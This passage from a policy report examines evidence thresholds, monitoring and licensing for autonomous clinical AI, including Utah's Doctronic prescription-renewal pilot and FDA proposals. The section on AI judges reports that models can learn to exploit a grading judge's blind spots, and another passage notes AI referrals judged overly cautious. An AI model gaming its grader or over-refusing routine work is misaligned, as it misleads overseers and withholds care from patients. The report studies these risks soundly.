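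The FDA has not settled what monitoring should involve. Its *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) notes that makers test many devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asks which measures hospitals and companies use, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance declines. The document says it is neither draft nor final guidance.

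### Planned changes and vendor updates

A hospital that detects a problem usually wants to change the system, and the changed system needs its own evidence. In the US, a maker can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA, describing future changes and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes, such as retraining, without a new submission (Medical Device Network, 2025). A plan for the sepsis model might allow yearly recalibration if each new version does at least as well as the old one on unseen data from three hospitals. Such a plan suits repeated small corrections, but it is a poor way to approve a move from recommending treatment to ordering it, because that move also removes the reviewer.

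In a 2025 survey of US hospitals, 77% used generative AI, which produces text or other content (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Of those, 85% had models from a third party, meaning neither the hospital nor the company that supplies its records software. A vendor may replace the underlying model without changing the product's name, and pooling results from before and after the change can hide a decline in performance.

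A hospital can keep a fixed set of cases with answers agreed by clinicians, and regularly rerun them through the system. If the system's answers shift beyond their normal variation, that suggests the system has changed. The fixed cases gradually stop resembling current patients, so the hospital also needs new ones. It can ask in its contract for advance notice of updates and the right to stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.

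The version in use can differ from the tested one even when no vendor is involved. SPARRA's developers could not take their trained model out of a secure data environment because it might have leaked patients' information. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how they retrained it elsewhere, with different software versions and a different split of the data. They then compared the AUC and calibration of the two models before deployment.

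### AI judges that select updates

Clinicians can't read everything that language models now write. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) mentions one company whose software drafts notes for more than a million medical visits a week. Developers therefore use AI judges, models that grade another system's output against written criteria. If developers keep whichever version of the system scores highest, or train it on the scores, the judge's blind spots affect patient care.

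Suppose an AI scribe writes up visits, and the judge that scores its notes has no criterion for follow-up instructions. Version A makes visible mistakes in 5% of notes and omits an emergency instruction in another 2%. Version B makes visible mistakes in 3% and omits the instruction in another 10%. The judge scores B higher, although 13% of B's notes are faulty and only 7% of A's. Adding the missing criterion may not solve the problem. In one study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, eight judge designs were good at detecting added or altered facts but detected removed facts little better than chance. In another, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

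A judge is also less useful for monitoring than its speed suggests. Suppose it reads all 100 prescription renewals a day, catches half of the serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct renewals. If serious errors double from 1% to 2% of renewals, the share of renewals it flags rises only from 5.45% to 5.9%. Detecting that rise takes about 16,000 cases, or 160 days, which is twice as long as a clinician reviewing ten cases a day would need. If clinicians check the five or six cases the judge flags each day and count only confirmed errors, detection takes about 16 days. But if the judge cannot detect any of the new errors, the count of confirmed errors will not rise, so clinicians also need to review a random sample of unflagged cases.

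Abou Mrad and colleagues want any change that a judge selects to be compared directly with the version it would replace. The cases must have played no part in development, and the assessors must not know which version produced which output or how the judge scored it. Once the results start to guide further revisions, those cases no longer provide an independent test. To monitor the system after release, they propose a CUSUM chart of how often clinicians disagree with the judge on audited cases. A rise could come from the judge, the clinical system or the mix of patients, so an alarm should prompt a review of all three.

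They concede that the evidence is early, with preprints making up 19 of their 66 references, and that nobody has tested whether their requirements are feasible. The two clinical studies they cite of models learning to exploit a judge did not measure harm to patients. The FDA's guidance on change control plans recommends keeping test data separate from development, but it sets no pass marks for judges, and a 2026 FDA discussion paper does not specify what evidence a judge-selected change needs. Until the FDA specifies this, a maker could have an update approved in principle and then let a judge with unknown blind spots choose its content.

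### What a rollback rule must specify

A rollback rule says when a hospital will withdraw an update or reduce a system's autonomy. If the staff write it only after an alarm, they may be tempted to explain the alarm away. It needs to specify:

- the measure, how the hospital samples cases for it, and who judges them
- the alarm limit, the chance of a false alarm, and how long a given deterioration could go unnoticed
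- events that require action without waiting for the chart, such as a death linked to the system or an unannounced vendor update
- who can stop the system, within what time, and whether it stops automatically if that person can't be reached
- what replaces it, and who has checked that the replacement works
- how the hospital will find and recheck patients already treated
- what evidence the system needs before it may act alone again

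Choosing what takes over when a system is switched off needs the most thought. Restoring the previous version helps if an update caused the problem. If the patients or the records have changed, the previous version will probably fail too, and it is safer to have clinicians approve each renewal in advance again. That requires enough clinicians to approve 100 renewals a day at short notice, which a clinic may no longer have after a year of automation. Switching off a judge that blocks unsafe outputs can also remove a safeguard, so Abou Mrad and colleagues want the fallback verified before release.

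For the renewal software, a rule might require clinicians to audit 50 random cases a day and chart the errors. If errors crossed the chart's limit, or one patient came to serious harm, the software would stop issuing renewals within the hour and send each request to a clinician. The clinic would then recheck every renewal issued since errors began to rise. The software could resume only after it had handled a fixed number of cases under supervision and the upper confidence limit on its error rate was below a level the clinic had set in advance.

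## How much evidence for how much autonomy

The renewal software in the last example could act alone again once the upper limit on its error rate fell below a level the clinic had set in advance. The clinic can work out that level by comparing the cost of a review with the harm it prevents.

### When a review costs more than it prevents

Removing human review is worthwhile when

error rate × share of errors a reviewer would catch × harm per error < cost of a review

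Removing review is justified only if the harm that an average review prevents is less than the cost of the review. That cost includes the clinician's time, the patient's wait and the harm to people who give up and go without treatment. Suppose a review costs $20 in all, reviewers catch half of the errors, and each error does $50,000 of harm. Removing review then adds $25,000 of expected harm per error, so the error rate must be below 20/25,000, or 0.08%, which is one error in 1,250 cases.

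A clinic can also give up review in stages, for example by letting the software issue a renewal and having a clinician check it within a day. Suppose half of the $20 is the clinician's time and half is the cost of waiting, and a check within a day prevents 80% of the harm that an earlier check would.

| Change | Saved per case | Added harm per error | Error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| From review before issue to review within a day | $10 of waiting | $5,000 | 0.2% |
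| From review within a day to no review | $10 of clinician's time | $20,000 | 0.05% |

The error rate must be lower than the 0.08% calculated above to justify dropping the late check, because a late check costs half as much as an early one and keeps most of the protection. At 0.06%, for example, checking within a day is better than checking first or not checking at all.

The formula shows only whether a review is worth its cost. If reviewers approve everything without reading it, they catch no errors, so the formula favors removing them no matter how often the software is wrong. The software may still be too dangerous to use, and the clinic has to judge that separately by comparing it with the care patients would otherwise get.

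### What a run without errors shows

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 250 cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 15 times the limit in the example. Showing that the rate is below 0.08% takes about 3/0.0008, or 3,750, cases without an error.

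One error in the 3,750 cases raises the requirement to about 5,900, and three errors raise it to about 9,700. Even software with a true error rate of 0.04%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of getting through all 3,750 without an error.

The amount of evidence required rises in proportion to the harm. The table uses the same assumptions as before: a review costs $20, and reviewers catch half of the errors. The amounts of harm are invented.

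| Medicine | Harm per error | Error rate must be below | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin D supplement | $1,000 | 4% | about 75 |
| Blood-pressure drug | $50,000 | 0.08% | 3,750 |
| Blood thinner | $500,000 | 0.008% | 37,500 |

All three kinds of medicine were on the list that Utah originally approved for Doctronic, the prescription chatbot.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Some evidence suggests that reviewers catch fewer errors than one might hope. In the mammography experiments described earlier, wrong AI suggestions swayed even experienced radiologists, and nurses at two Duke hospitals ignored 86% of an early warning score's alerts. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds that busy clinicians who must verify every case tend to start dismissing or overriding alerts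 out of habit. Reviews of prescription renewals may be especially prone to this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes clinicians who cover for colleagues and work through queues of refill requests with little review of each patient's recent results, though it notes that precise national data are limited.

None of this measures what share of an AI system's errors a reviewer catches in routine work, and that share may fall as the software improves. At an error rate of 0.08%, a clinician who reads 100 renewals a day would have one error to catch about every two and a half working weeks, which makes it hard to stay alert.

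A clinic can measure the share by planting known errors among the cases and stopping them before they reach a pharmacy. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the share is about 40% to 60%, and the permitted error rate in the example is between 0.10% and 0.07%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, which is difficult if nobody yet knows how the software fails.

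Two clinicians can also estimate how many errors they missed, without planted errors, by independently reading the same cases. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The first clinician caught six of the second's ten, or 60%, so the first clinician's 12 errors are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 20. Four of those 20 are on neither list. If both clinicians tend to miss the same kinds of error, the true total is higher.

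A clean record is also weaker evidence when reviewers miss errors. If they overlook half of the errors, finding none in 3,750 cases shows only that the true rate is below 0.16%. Lowering that limit to 0.08% would take 7,500 cases with no errors found, or a more careful audit of 3,750.

### Utah's prescription pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets numerical evidence thresholds for Doctronic and has three phases. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is still labeled a draft.

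| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals, each month |

Press accounts of these phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, while the signed agreement sets it at 250 patients across all medicines. The Becker's figure matches the rule the state has since adopted, which is 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 10% of cases are checked in phase two, but under the agreement sampling starts only in phase three. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine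 with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* matches the agreement on both points.

If each of the first 1,250 patients renewed one prescription and no renewal was wrong, the upper limit on the error rate at the start of phase three would be 0.24%. That is three times the example's limit for a blood-pressure drug. The agreement also requires Doctronic to report how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with it and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but it sets no pass mark. The IDx-DR trial, by contrast, set its minimum sensitivity and specificity beforehand.

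In May the state released results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those cases and usually agreed with the AI, so at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians thought 31% of the AI's referrals were overly cautious.

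Out of 100 requests, the AI recommended renewal for about 72, the first physician questioned six or seven of those, and about two were still in doubt after the second reading. The second physician read just the questioned renewals, so the second reading could only raise the agreement figure. It also can't show how many errors the first physician missed, since that would require both physicians to read the same full set of cases.

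Most of the unresolved 3% of cases were probably not $50,000 errors, so that rate can't be compared directly with the 0.08% limit. The Utah Office of AI Policy reported after about three months that the disagreements carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk". Under the formula, if physicians would have stopped 3% of renewals, a $20 review is worth its cost when those renewals would have done at least about $670 of harm each, on average. If one in 50 of them would have caused $50,000 of harm, the average would be at least $1,000.

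The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests the software's everyday judgement is good, but agreement is a poor measure for deciding on autonomy. If physicians disagree with each other on several renewals in every 100, the agreement rate won't reveal one serious error in 1,250. A threshold needs a separate count of serious errors, judged by people who don't know whether the AI or a physician made the decision.

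Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give the number of cases. The closest substitute is the company's figures for January to September, relayed by the blog Nonalgorithmic. Even if physicians had reviewed all 2,317 requests, the 13 safety concerns would be 0.56% of them. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in those nine months. At that pace, 3,750 renewals would take more than four and a half years.

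The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) sent the state a letter on 20 April asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and they had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. "I'm just very afraid that nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths," the board's chair had said in March, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

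The state refused a day later. Its reply, Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the software would have to show consistent safety before phase two. That answers the call for an immediate halt, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when a patient can receive a drug before any physician has made a decision. The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose that step until there is independently validated evidence of safety. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews behind the five-month figures, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

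Seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025, and the state could extend it once, by up to 12 more months. Utah has meanwhile expanded its experiment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists pilots by three other companies (Legion, Nolla and August AI) and reports that two health systems have signed on. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, describes new pilots that include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth.

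### Which cases count towards the total

The rule of three assumes that future cases come from the same mix as past ones and that the software stays the same. Doctronic's evidence before launch came from a task other than renewing prescriptions. In its proposal to the state, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care video visits in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, while a renewal depends on what has changed since the last prescription.

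Results from the pilot can also go out of date. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since physicians found many of its referrals overly cautious. If the system approved all the requests it had referred too cautiously, it would renew about 81 of every 100 instead of 72. About one renewal in nine would then be of a kind the software had never approved, and these would be the cases it had found least clear. The earlier clean cases would provide little evidence about them.

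The patients may change too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its memorandum that people who chose to use the service may differ from other patients in unknown ways. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses. People who would try this may be rare while a physician reads every request and more common once no physician does.

Each group of patients or medicines needs its own count for the same reason. If 38 of 3,750 clean renewals are for blood thinners, the limit is 0.08% overall but about 8% for blood thinners. Even counting by class can be misleading. Doctronic's original list put aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, two stronger blood thinners, so 250 clean renewals in that class could be mostly aspirin. It also put flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can itself cause them, in the same class as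 common cholesterol and blood-pressure pills.

Requiring 3,750 cases for each of the nine or more classes on the list would take at least 33,750 renewals. That is arguably too many, because one program handles all the classes and evidence about one is partly evidence about the others. If the software reads a pharmacy record correctly for a statin, it probably does so for a blood thinner. But it may not ask the right questions about bleeding, and thousands of statin renewals would not reveal that.

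A regulator can require less evidence if it limits the possible harm. The memorandum proposed removing flecainide from the list, and the Associated Press later reported that a drug for irregular heartbeats had been removed. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the memorandum proposed asking about bleeding before every refill and sending the request to a physician if any answer was worrying. It also proposed a first supply of 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 and current laboratory results on file.

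### Certifying the answers an agent is surest of

A system can also earn autonomy for some of its cases and leave the rest to clinicians. Qiu and colleagues tested a method for this in November 2026, on AI agents that question a patient, order tests and propose a diagnosis. They used Qwen3.5-4B, a language model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The method works as follows:

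1. The model conducts the consultation and submits a diagnosis.
2. The software hides the diagnosis and the reasoning, and asks the same model whether the collected findings are enough to support a diagnosis. The model has five possible answers, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The software reads the probability the model gives to each, corrects for the answers it tends to favour when it sees no findings at all, and combines them into a score from 0 to 1.
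3. The hospital runs this on 120 to 300 of its own cases with known diagnoses, and fixes the score that the top half of the cases reach.
4. It counts the correct diagnoses in that top half and calculates a lower limit for the true accuracy. If the limit is at least 95%, future cases that reach the fixed score pass without review, and clinicians check the others.
5. If the limit is below 95%, the agent repeats each consultation five times and the hospital tests the consensus diagnosis in the same way. If that fails too, clinicians review everything.

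The lower limit is a one-sided 95% Wilson bound. For an observed accuracy p in n accepted cases, with z = 1.645, it is

(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Of 300 calibration cases, 150 fall in the top half. If the model gets three of those wrong (98.0% correct), the lower bound on its accuracy is 95.1%, which passes. With four errors (97.3% correct), the bound is 94.2%, which fails. A hospital that looked only at observed accuracy would have accepted up to seven errors.

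The researchers simulated this 200 times on each of several sets of cases, drawing different calibration cases each time and testing the decision on the rest.

| Cases | Accuracy in the top half, one consultation | Result of the 200 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 551 with one of seven acute conditions | 98.9% | Passed and met the target on new cases in 99% |
| 599 with acute abdominal pain | 96.7% | Met the target in 96%, mostly after five consultations; passed wrongly in 3.5% |
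| 274 from many specialties | 55.5% | Never passed, even with the target lowered to 90% |
| 181 with liver cancer | 98.9% | Passed in 28%; clinicians reviewed everything in the rest |

The liver result shows how a small sample makes it harder to pass. With 120 calibration cases, only 60 are in the top half, and a single error among them is enough to fail. For the cases from many specialties, replacing the small model with a much stronger one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, raised accuracy in the top half to 86%, still too low to pass.

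The method's main attraction is that it reliably withheld autonomy where the agent was weak. False passes were rare partly because the calibration and test cases came from the same collections, as in internal validation. When the researchers added patients with a rarer type of liver cancer, accuracy in the top half fell to 88%. A hospital that had certified the agent on the original mix of patients would have been relying on an outdated result.

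The 95% target is also loose by the formula's standard. Among the acute cases, about 1.1% of the diagnoses that passed without review were wrong. If a review costs $20 and catches half of the errors, skipping it at that error rate is acceptable only if a wrong diagnosis costs less than about $3,700. Checking a whole consultation probably costs more than $20, but a missed appendicitis can cost far more than $3,700. With a 98% target, clinicians had to review everything in more than 85% of the simulations on both the acute and the abdominal cases. Certifying 99.92%, the accuracy the renewal example requires, would take about 3,400 accepted cases without an error, or about 6,800 calibration cases.

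### Putting a price on harm

Any threshold implies a price for an injury or a death, though many people will object to setting one. A rule that ended review after 250 clean cases would accept an error rate of up to 1.2%. If a review costs $20 and catches half of the errors, that rule makes sense only if an error costs less than about $3,300. A regulator that finds this figure too low for a blood thinner has a reason to ask for more cases, even if it doesn't know the right figure. It can also try a range of prices, and if the software fails at every plausible one, the regulator doesn't need to choose among them.

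A company's willingness to remove review is weak evidence that removing it is safe for patients when the company's liability for errors is capped. According to the memorandum, Doctronic's terms of service capped its damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees, though the memorandum proposed that the cap not apply to renewals in the pilot. A company that saved $20 by dropping each review and risked only $200 per error would save money at any error rate below 10%.

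### Shared causes and repeated attempts

Errors often share a cause, which makes a large sample less informative than its size suggests. Suppose 3,750 error-free renewals come from 1,250 patients with three medicines each, and an overlooked kidney disease would make all three of a patient's renewals wrong. The sample contains only 1,250 independent tests, so the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.08% to 0.24%.

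Repeating a consultation doesn't help with such errors. In the liver cases of Qiu and colleagues, the model often made the same mistake in all five runs when the radiologist's conclusions were missing, because every run lacked the same information. Repetition did help in the abdominal pain cases. For one patient with an inflamed gallbladder, the first run gave the wrong diagnosis and the other four gave the right one.

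A developer can also pass by trying often enough. Suppose software errs in 1.2% of cases and the rule requires 250 clean cases in a row. The software has about a 5% chance of passing on the first 250 cases, but about an 80% chance of producing at least one such run within 2,500. Restarting the count after every error, without changing the software, therefore lets most bad systems pass eventually. The regulator can instead fix the number of attempts and divide the 5% risk of a false pass among them. With five attempts, each would need about 5,760 clean cases to show an error rate below 0.08%.

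Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results causes the same problem. When Qiu and colleagues searched their calibration data for the cut-off that accepted the most cases, the agent missed its accuracy target on new cases much more often. They therefore require hospitals to set the share of accepted cases before seeing the results.

### Comparison with current care

The state's best argument for the pilot is that ordinary renewals are far from perfect. Most US states, including Utah, let pharmacists give some emergency refills based on the pharmacy's own records, and telehealth doctors routinely renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they can't see. The memorandum argues that requiring Doctronic to obtain full medical records would hold it to a standard that several existing services don't meet. It also cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

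But the memorandum includes points that weaken its own comparison. A chatbot can't examine the patient, as an emergency doctor can, or know them personally, as a local pharmacist may. Past records also matter most for long-term illness, which accounts for most of Doctronic's renewals.

Whether current care is the right comparison depends on what patients would get without the autonomous system. If the alternative is the same software with a physician who reads every request, the formula applies as it stands. If the physician can't keep up, the cost of review rises. Suppose one patient in 50 gives up waiting, and going without the medicine costs each of them $2,500. This adds $50 per review to the $10 for the clinician's time. At $60 per review, the permitted error rate rises to 0.24%, and 1,250 clean cases are enough. Utah's first two phases have the same number of patients, so the pilot's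 size could be defensible for moderately risky drugs if the loss of access is that large. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of the pilot's benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

If the alternative is a hurried clinician who approves refills from a queue, the software has to do at least as well as that clinician, and somebody has to measure both in the same way. Suppose each makes a serious error in 1% of renewals. A study would need about 4,900 renewals from each to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the software is no more than half a percentage point worse. An audit could use past renewals for the clinicians, but the software's renewals have to come from new patients, because the software bases its decision partly on their answers to its questions.

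## Proposals for licensing and regulating autonomous clinical AI

A clinic can calculate an evidence threshold for its own software, but no US authority is clearly responsible for setting one for everyone. Slides in Utah's public notices list what is missing, including a framework for an AI system's competency, scope and oversight, a standard way to report near misses, and a clear boundary between a pilot and ordinary use. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would fill the gap.

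| Proposal | Who decides | Evidence before a system acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper | The FDA | Benchmark tests and clinical confirmation, scaled to risk |
| Clinical licence | A new federal board or office | An exam, then supervised practice |
| Earlier release | The FDA, using the maker's data | Less before release, more afterwards |
| End of compulsory review | Unsettled | Studies in which AI alone outperforms doctors |
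| Utah's draft law | The state, one agreement at a time | Whatever each agreement requires |

### The FDA's grid of independence and harm

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) is a discussion paper. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not convey what evidence the agency will expect in future applications. Guidance may be years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed several years later, according to an alert from the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

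The FDA would rank each function of a device on how independently it acts and on how serious the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving neutral information, to urging a particular action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, gives the agency's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while telling a person with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though it is only advice. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself.

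The agency would judge an output by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a recommendation would not lower its rank. Software for patients may rank higher than the same software for clinicians, because patients can't check the answer. Excessive caution also counts as a fault, because a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency department does harm.

The grid is attractive because it ties the evidence required to what the software does, whatever technology is inside. Its axes also correspond to two terms in the previous section's cost formula. The seriousness of a wrong output is the harm per error, and the software's independence affects the share of errors that a person catches. But the formula gives the number of clean cases needed for each medicine, while the FDA's grid would only rank blood thinners above vitamin D. Covington points out that the agency does not set a level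 of scrutiny for any region of the grid or explain how the regions relate to the three risk classes in device law.

Disputes over where a function belongs on the grid are hard to settle without figures. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argues that prescription renewal can't safely be treated as low risk, because the patient's condition may have changed or laboratory work may be overdue. A company that regards renewal as paperwork would place it much lower on the grid, and neither side could say how many more cases the higher placement requires.

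### Benchmarks, confirmation and files on foundation models

A device that accepts any question can't be tested on every question, and the FDA thinks that even testing a representative sample may be impractical, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The agency therefore proposes to test competencies, as medical schools and boards do with doctors. Innolitics lists ten, including recognising an emergency, staying within the intended scope when a user pushes against it, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible step. Makers would have to test the finished device, since the foundation model may behave differently once a company has added instructions and tools. They would also set the pass marks in advance and use assessors independent of both the maker and the model's developer. A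 language model used as an assessor would have to be independent too, although it can still have blind spots.

Two of the ten concern generalisation. One covers repeated runs and reworded questions, and the other covers differences between patients, such as dialect and literacy. As Innolitics lists them, neither names another hospital or a later year, which is where many of the prediction models in this report failed. That kind of testing would have to come from the next stage, clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five approaches. They run from least to most rigorous:

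1. running the device on past patients' real inputs
2. silent deployment, which the FDA calls shadow deployment
3. consultations with trained actors
4. clinicians' judgements of real cases
5. a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

Not every device would need the last of these. In the first approach, makers could add synthetic cases where real data are scarce. Real data are usually scarce for the same groups that the training data under-represented, so a model that generates synthetic cases may represent those patients just as poorly.

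The FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel's consensus or with "a median clinician in practice" when its answers can't be marked simply right or wrong. A device that only matches the median clinician does worse than half of them, which may be acceptable in a town with no doctor but not in a university hospital. The agency also asks how large such studies should be.

To address unknown training data, the FDA proposes a voluntary file on each foundation model. The model's developer would describe its architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and its results for subgroups, and would commit to announcing updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications, with the developer's permission. Filing would not authorise the model for any use, so each maker would still have to provide evidence for its own device (Applied Clinical Trials,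 2026). The FDA would keep the file confidential, which should make developers more willing to disclose, but a hospital would still not learn which groups it ought to test. The agency concedes that developers have limited incentive to disclose anything and asks what would encourage them to file.

### A licence to practise

Current rules for medical software suit narrow products from a single maker, but a generative model can perform many tasks and may be built by one company, trained further by a second and given plug-ins by others. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing such systems much as states license doctors and nurse practitioners. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a system would pass technical tests and then work under supervision in accredited health systems, as in a residency.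 Its licence would name the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Hospitals would decide which of those functions to allow locally. The system would retake updated tests every year, and a board could suspend it.

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) proposes licences for AI systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost its physicians. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe, and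 would expire after a year or two.

Bergman's best argument is that autonomous AI can expand access to care. Clinicians are scarce, so AI that helps them work faster can add only so much care, whereas a system that handles some cases alone adds capacity. The licence also fits the record of prediction models better than a one-time approval does. It covers a defined setting, so a good result in one clinic doesn't automatically extend to another, and it has an expiry date, which developers of prediction models seldom state. Bergman cites the Epic sepsis model as the reason hospitals must still validate a licensed system on their own patients.

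The supervised period would supply most of the evidence, so its length matters more than the exam score, but Bergman does not say in the interview how long it should be. If it covered 250 patients, as in the first phase of Utah's pilot, a system with no observed errors could still have a true error rate of 1.2%. Yearly renewal would also miss sudden changes, such as the surge in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic.

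Supporters of licensing disagree about who should issue the licence. Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certification would bind the states. AI companies are also lobbying for a single national system, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model law for states, would give new systems a two-year provisional licence. To keep doctors from protecting their own trade, it would also require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what a licensed AI may do. This would make it harder for a board to narrow a system's scope after bad results.

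### What an exam predicts

Exams for doctors work partly because, in people, medical knowledge tends to develop together with abilities that the exams do not test. A student who can explain how blood thinners interact with other drugs has usually also spent years around patients and learned to notice when one looks unwell and to ask a colleague for help. A language model acquires its knowledge from text, possibly including the exam questions, so its score is weaker evidence of those other abilities. The FDA's paper lists contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, as one problem with public benchmarks. Another is saturation, when most models score near the top and the test no longer separates them.

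Earlier examples support the same conclusion. Chatbots that did well when tested alone did badly once volunteers used them, and Qiu and colleagues' small diagnostic model was far less accurate on cases from many specialties than on acute ones. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which a language model improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

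A weakness in a licensed model can also affect more patients than the same weakness in a single doctor. Suppose one in 100 doctors who pass the exam tends to overlook the risk of bleeding. About 1% of patients then have such a doctor. If a model that passes has a 1% chance of the same weakness, the average risk to patients is the same, but a single mistaken licence exposes every patient the model treats.

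An exam is still useful for screening out systems with little effort before they take up a supervisor's time. A model that can't calculate a dose on paper shouldn't do so in a clinic, so failing is informative even if passing is not.

### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The FDA asks in its paper whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for closer monitoring once it is in use. Innolitics, whose author proposed this trade to the agency in 2024, considers it the most important idea in the paper. The argument has four premises:

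1. A study before release tests one version on one group of patients, so its results may not hold for later versions or other places.
2. Monitoring detects failures that no earlier study could have predicted.
3. Somebody corrects or stops the system before it harms many patients.
4. Patients would lose more by waiting for the system than they lose through its early errors.

The history of prediction models supports the claim that studies done before release cannot fully show how a model will perform in use. Epic's sepsis model performed worse in Michigan than Epic had reported, and no one studying it in 2019 could have predicted how COVID-19 would affect its alerts.

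Monitoring is a weaker part of proposals to accept less evidence before release in exchange for more afterwards, because few of the AI health tools registered with the FDA have a surveillance plan. Device makers have also resisted a general duty to monitor. In comments on a 2025 FDA consultation, the trade group AdvaMed called for relying on existing quality rules and warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements", MedTech Dive reported. Without a firm duty to collect evidence after release, the exchange simply lowers the threshold. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) observes that the FDA's device centre has in practice been reluctant to make such exchanges. Comments on the August paper closed on 19 October, and Innolitics had announced it would file one in favour.

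Whether correction comes soon enough depends on how many patients the system treats before then. In the previous section's example of blood-pressure renewals, a review before issue costs $20 and catches half the errors, and each error does $50,000 of harm. The software handles 100 renewals a day. A regulator can require 3,750 reviewed cases before release, or release the software after 250 and have clinicians audit ten renewals a day from then on. Early release lets as many as 3,500 renewals go out without prior review.

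| True error rate | Renewals without prior review | Saved on reviews | Added harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 3,500 | $70,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 gained |
| 1% | 2,000 | $40,000 | $500,000 | $460,000 lost |

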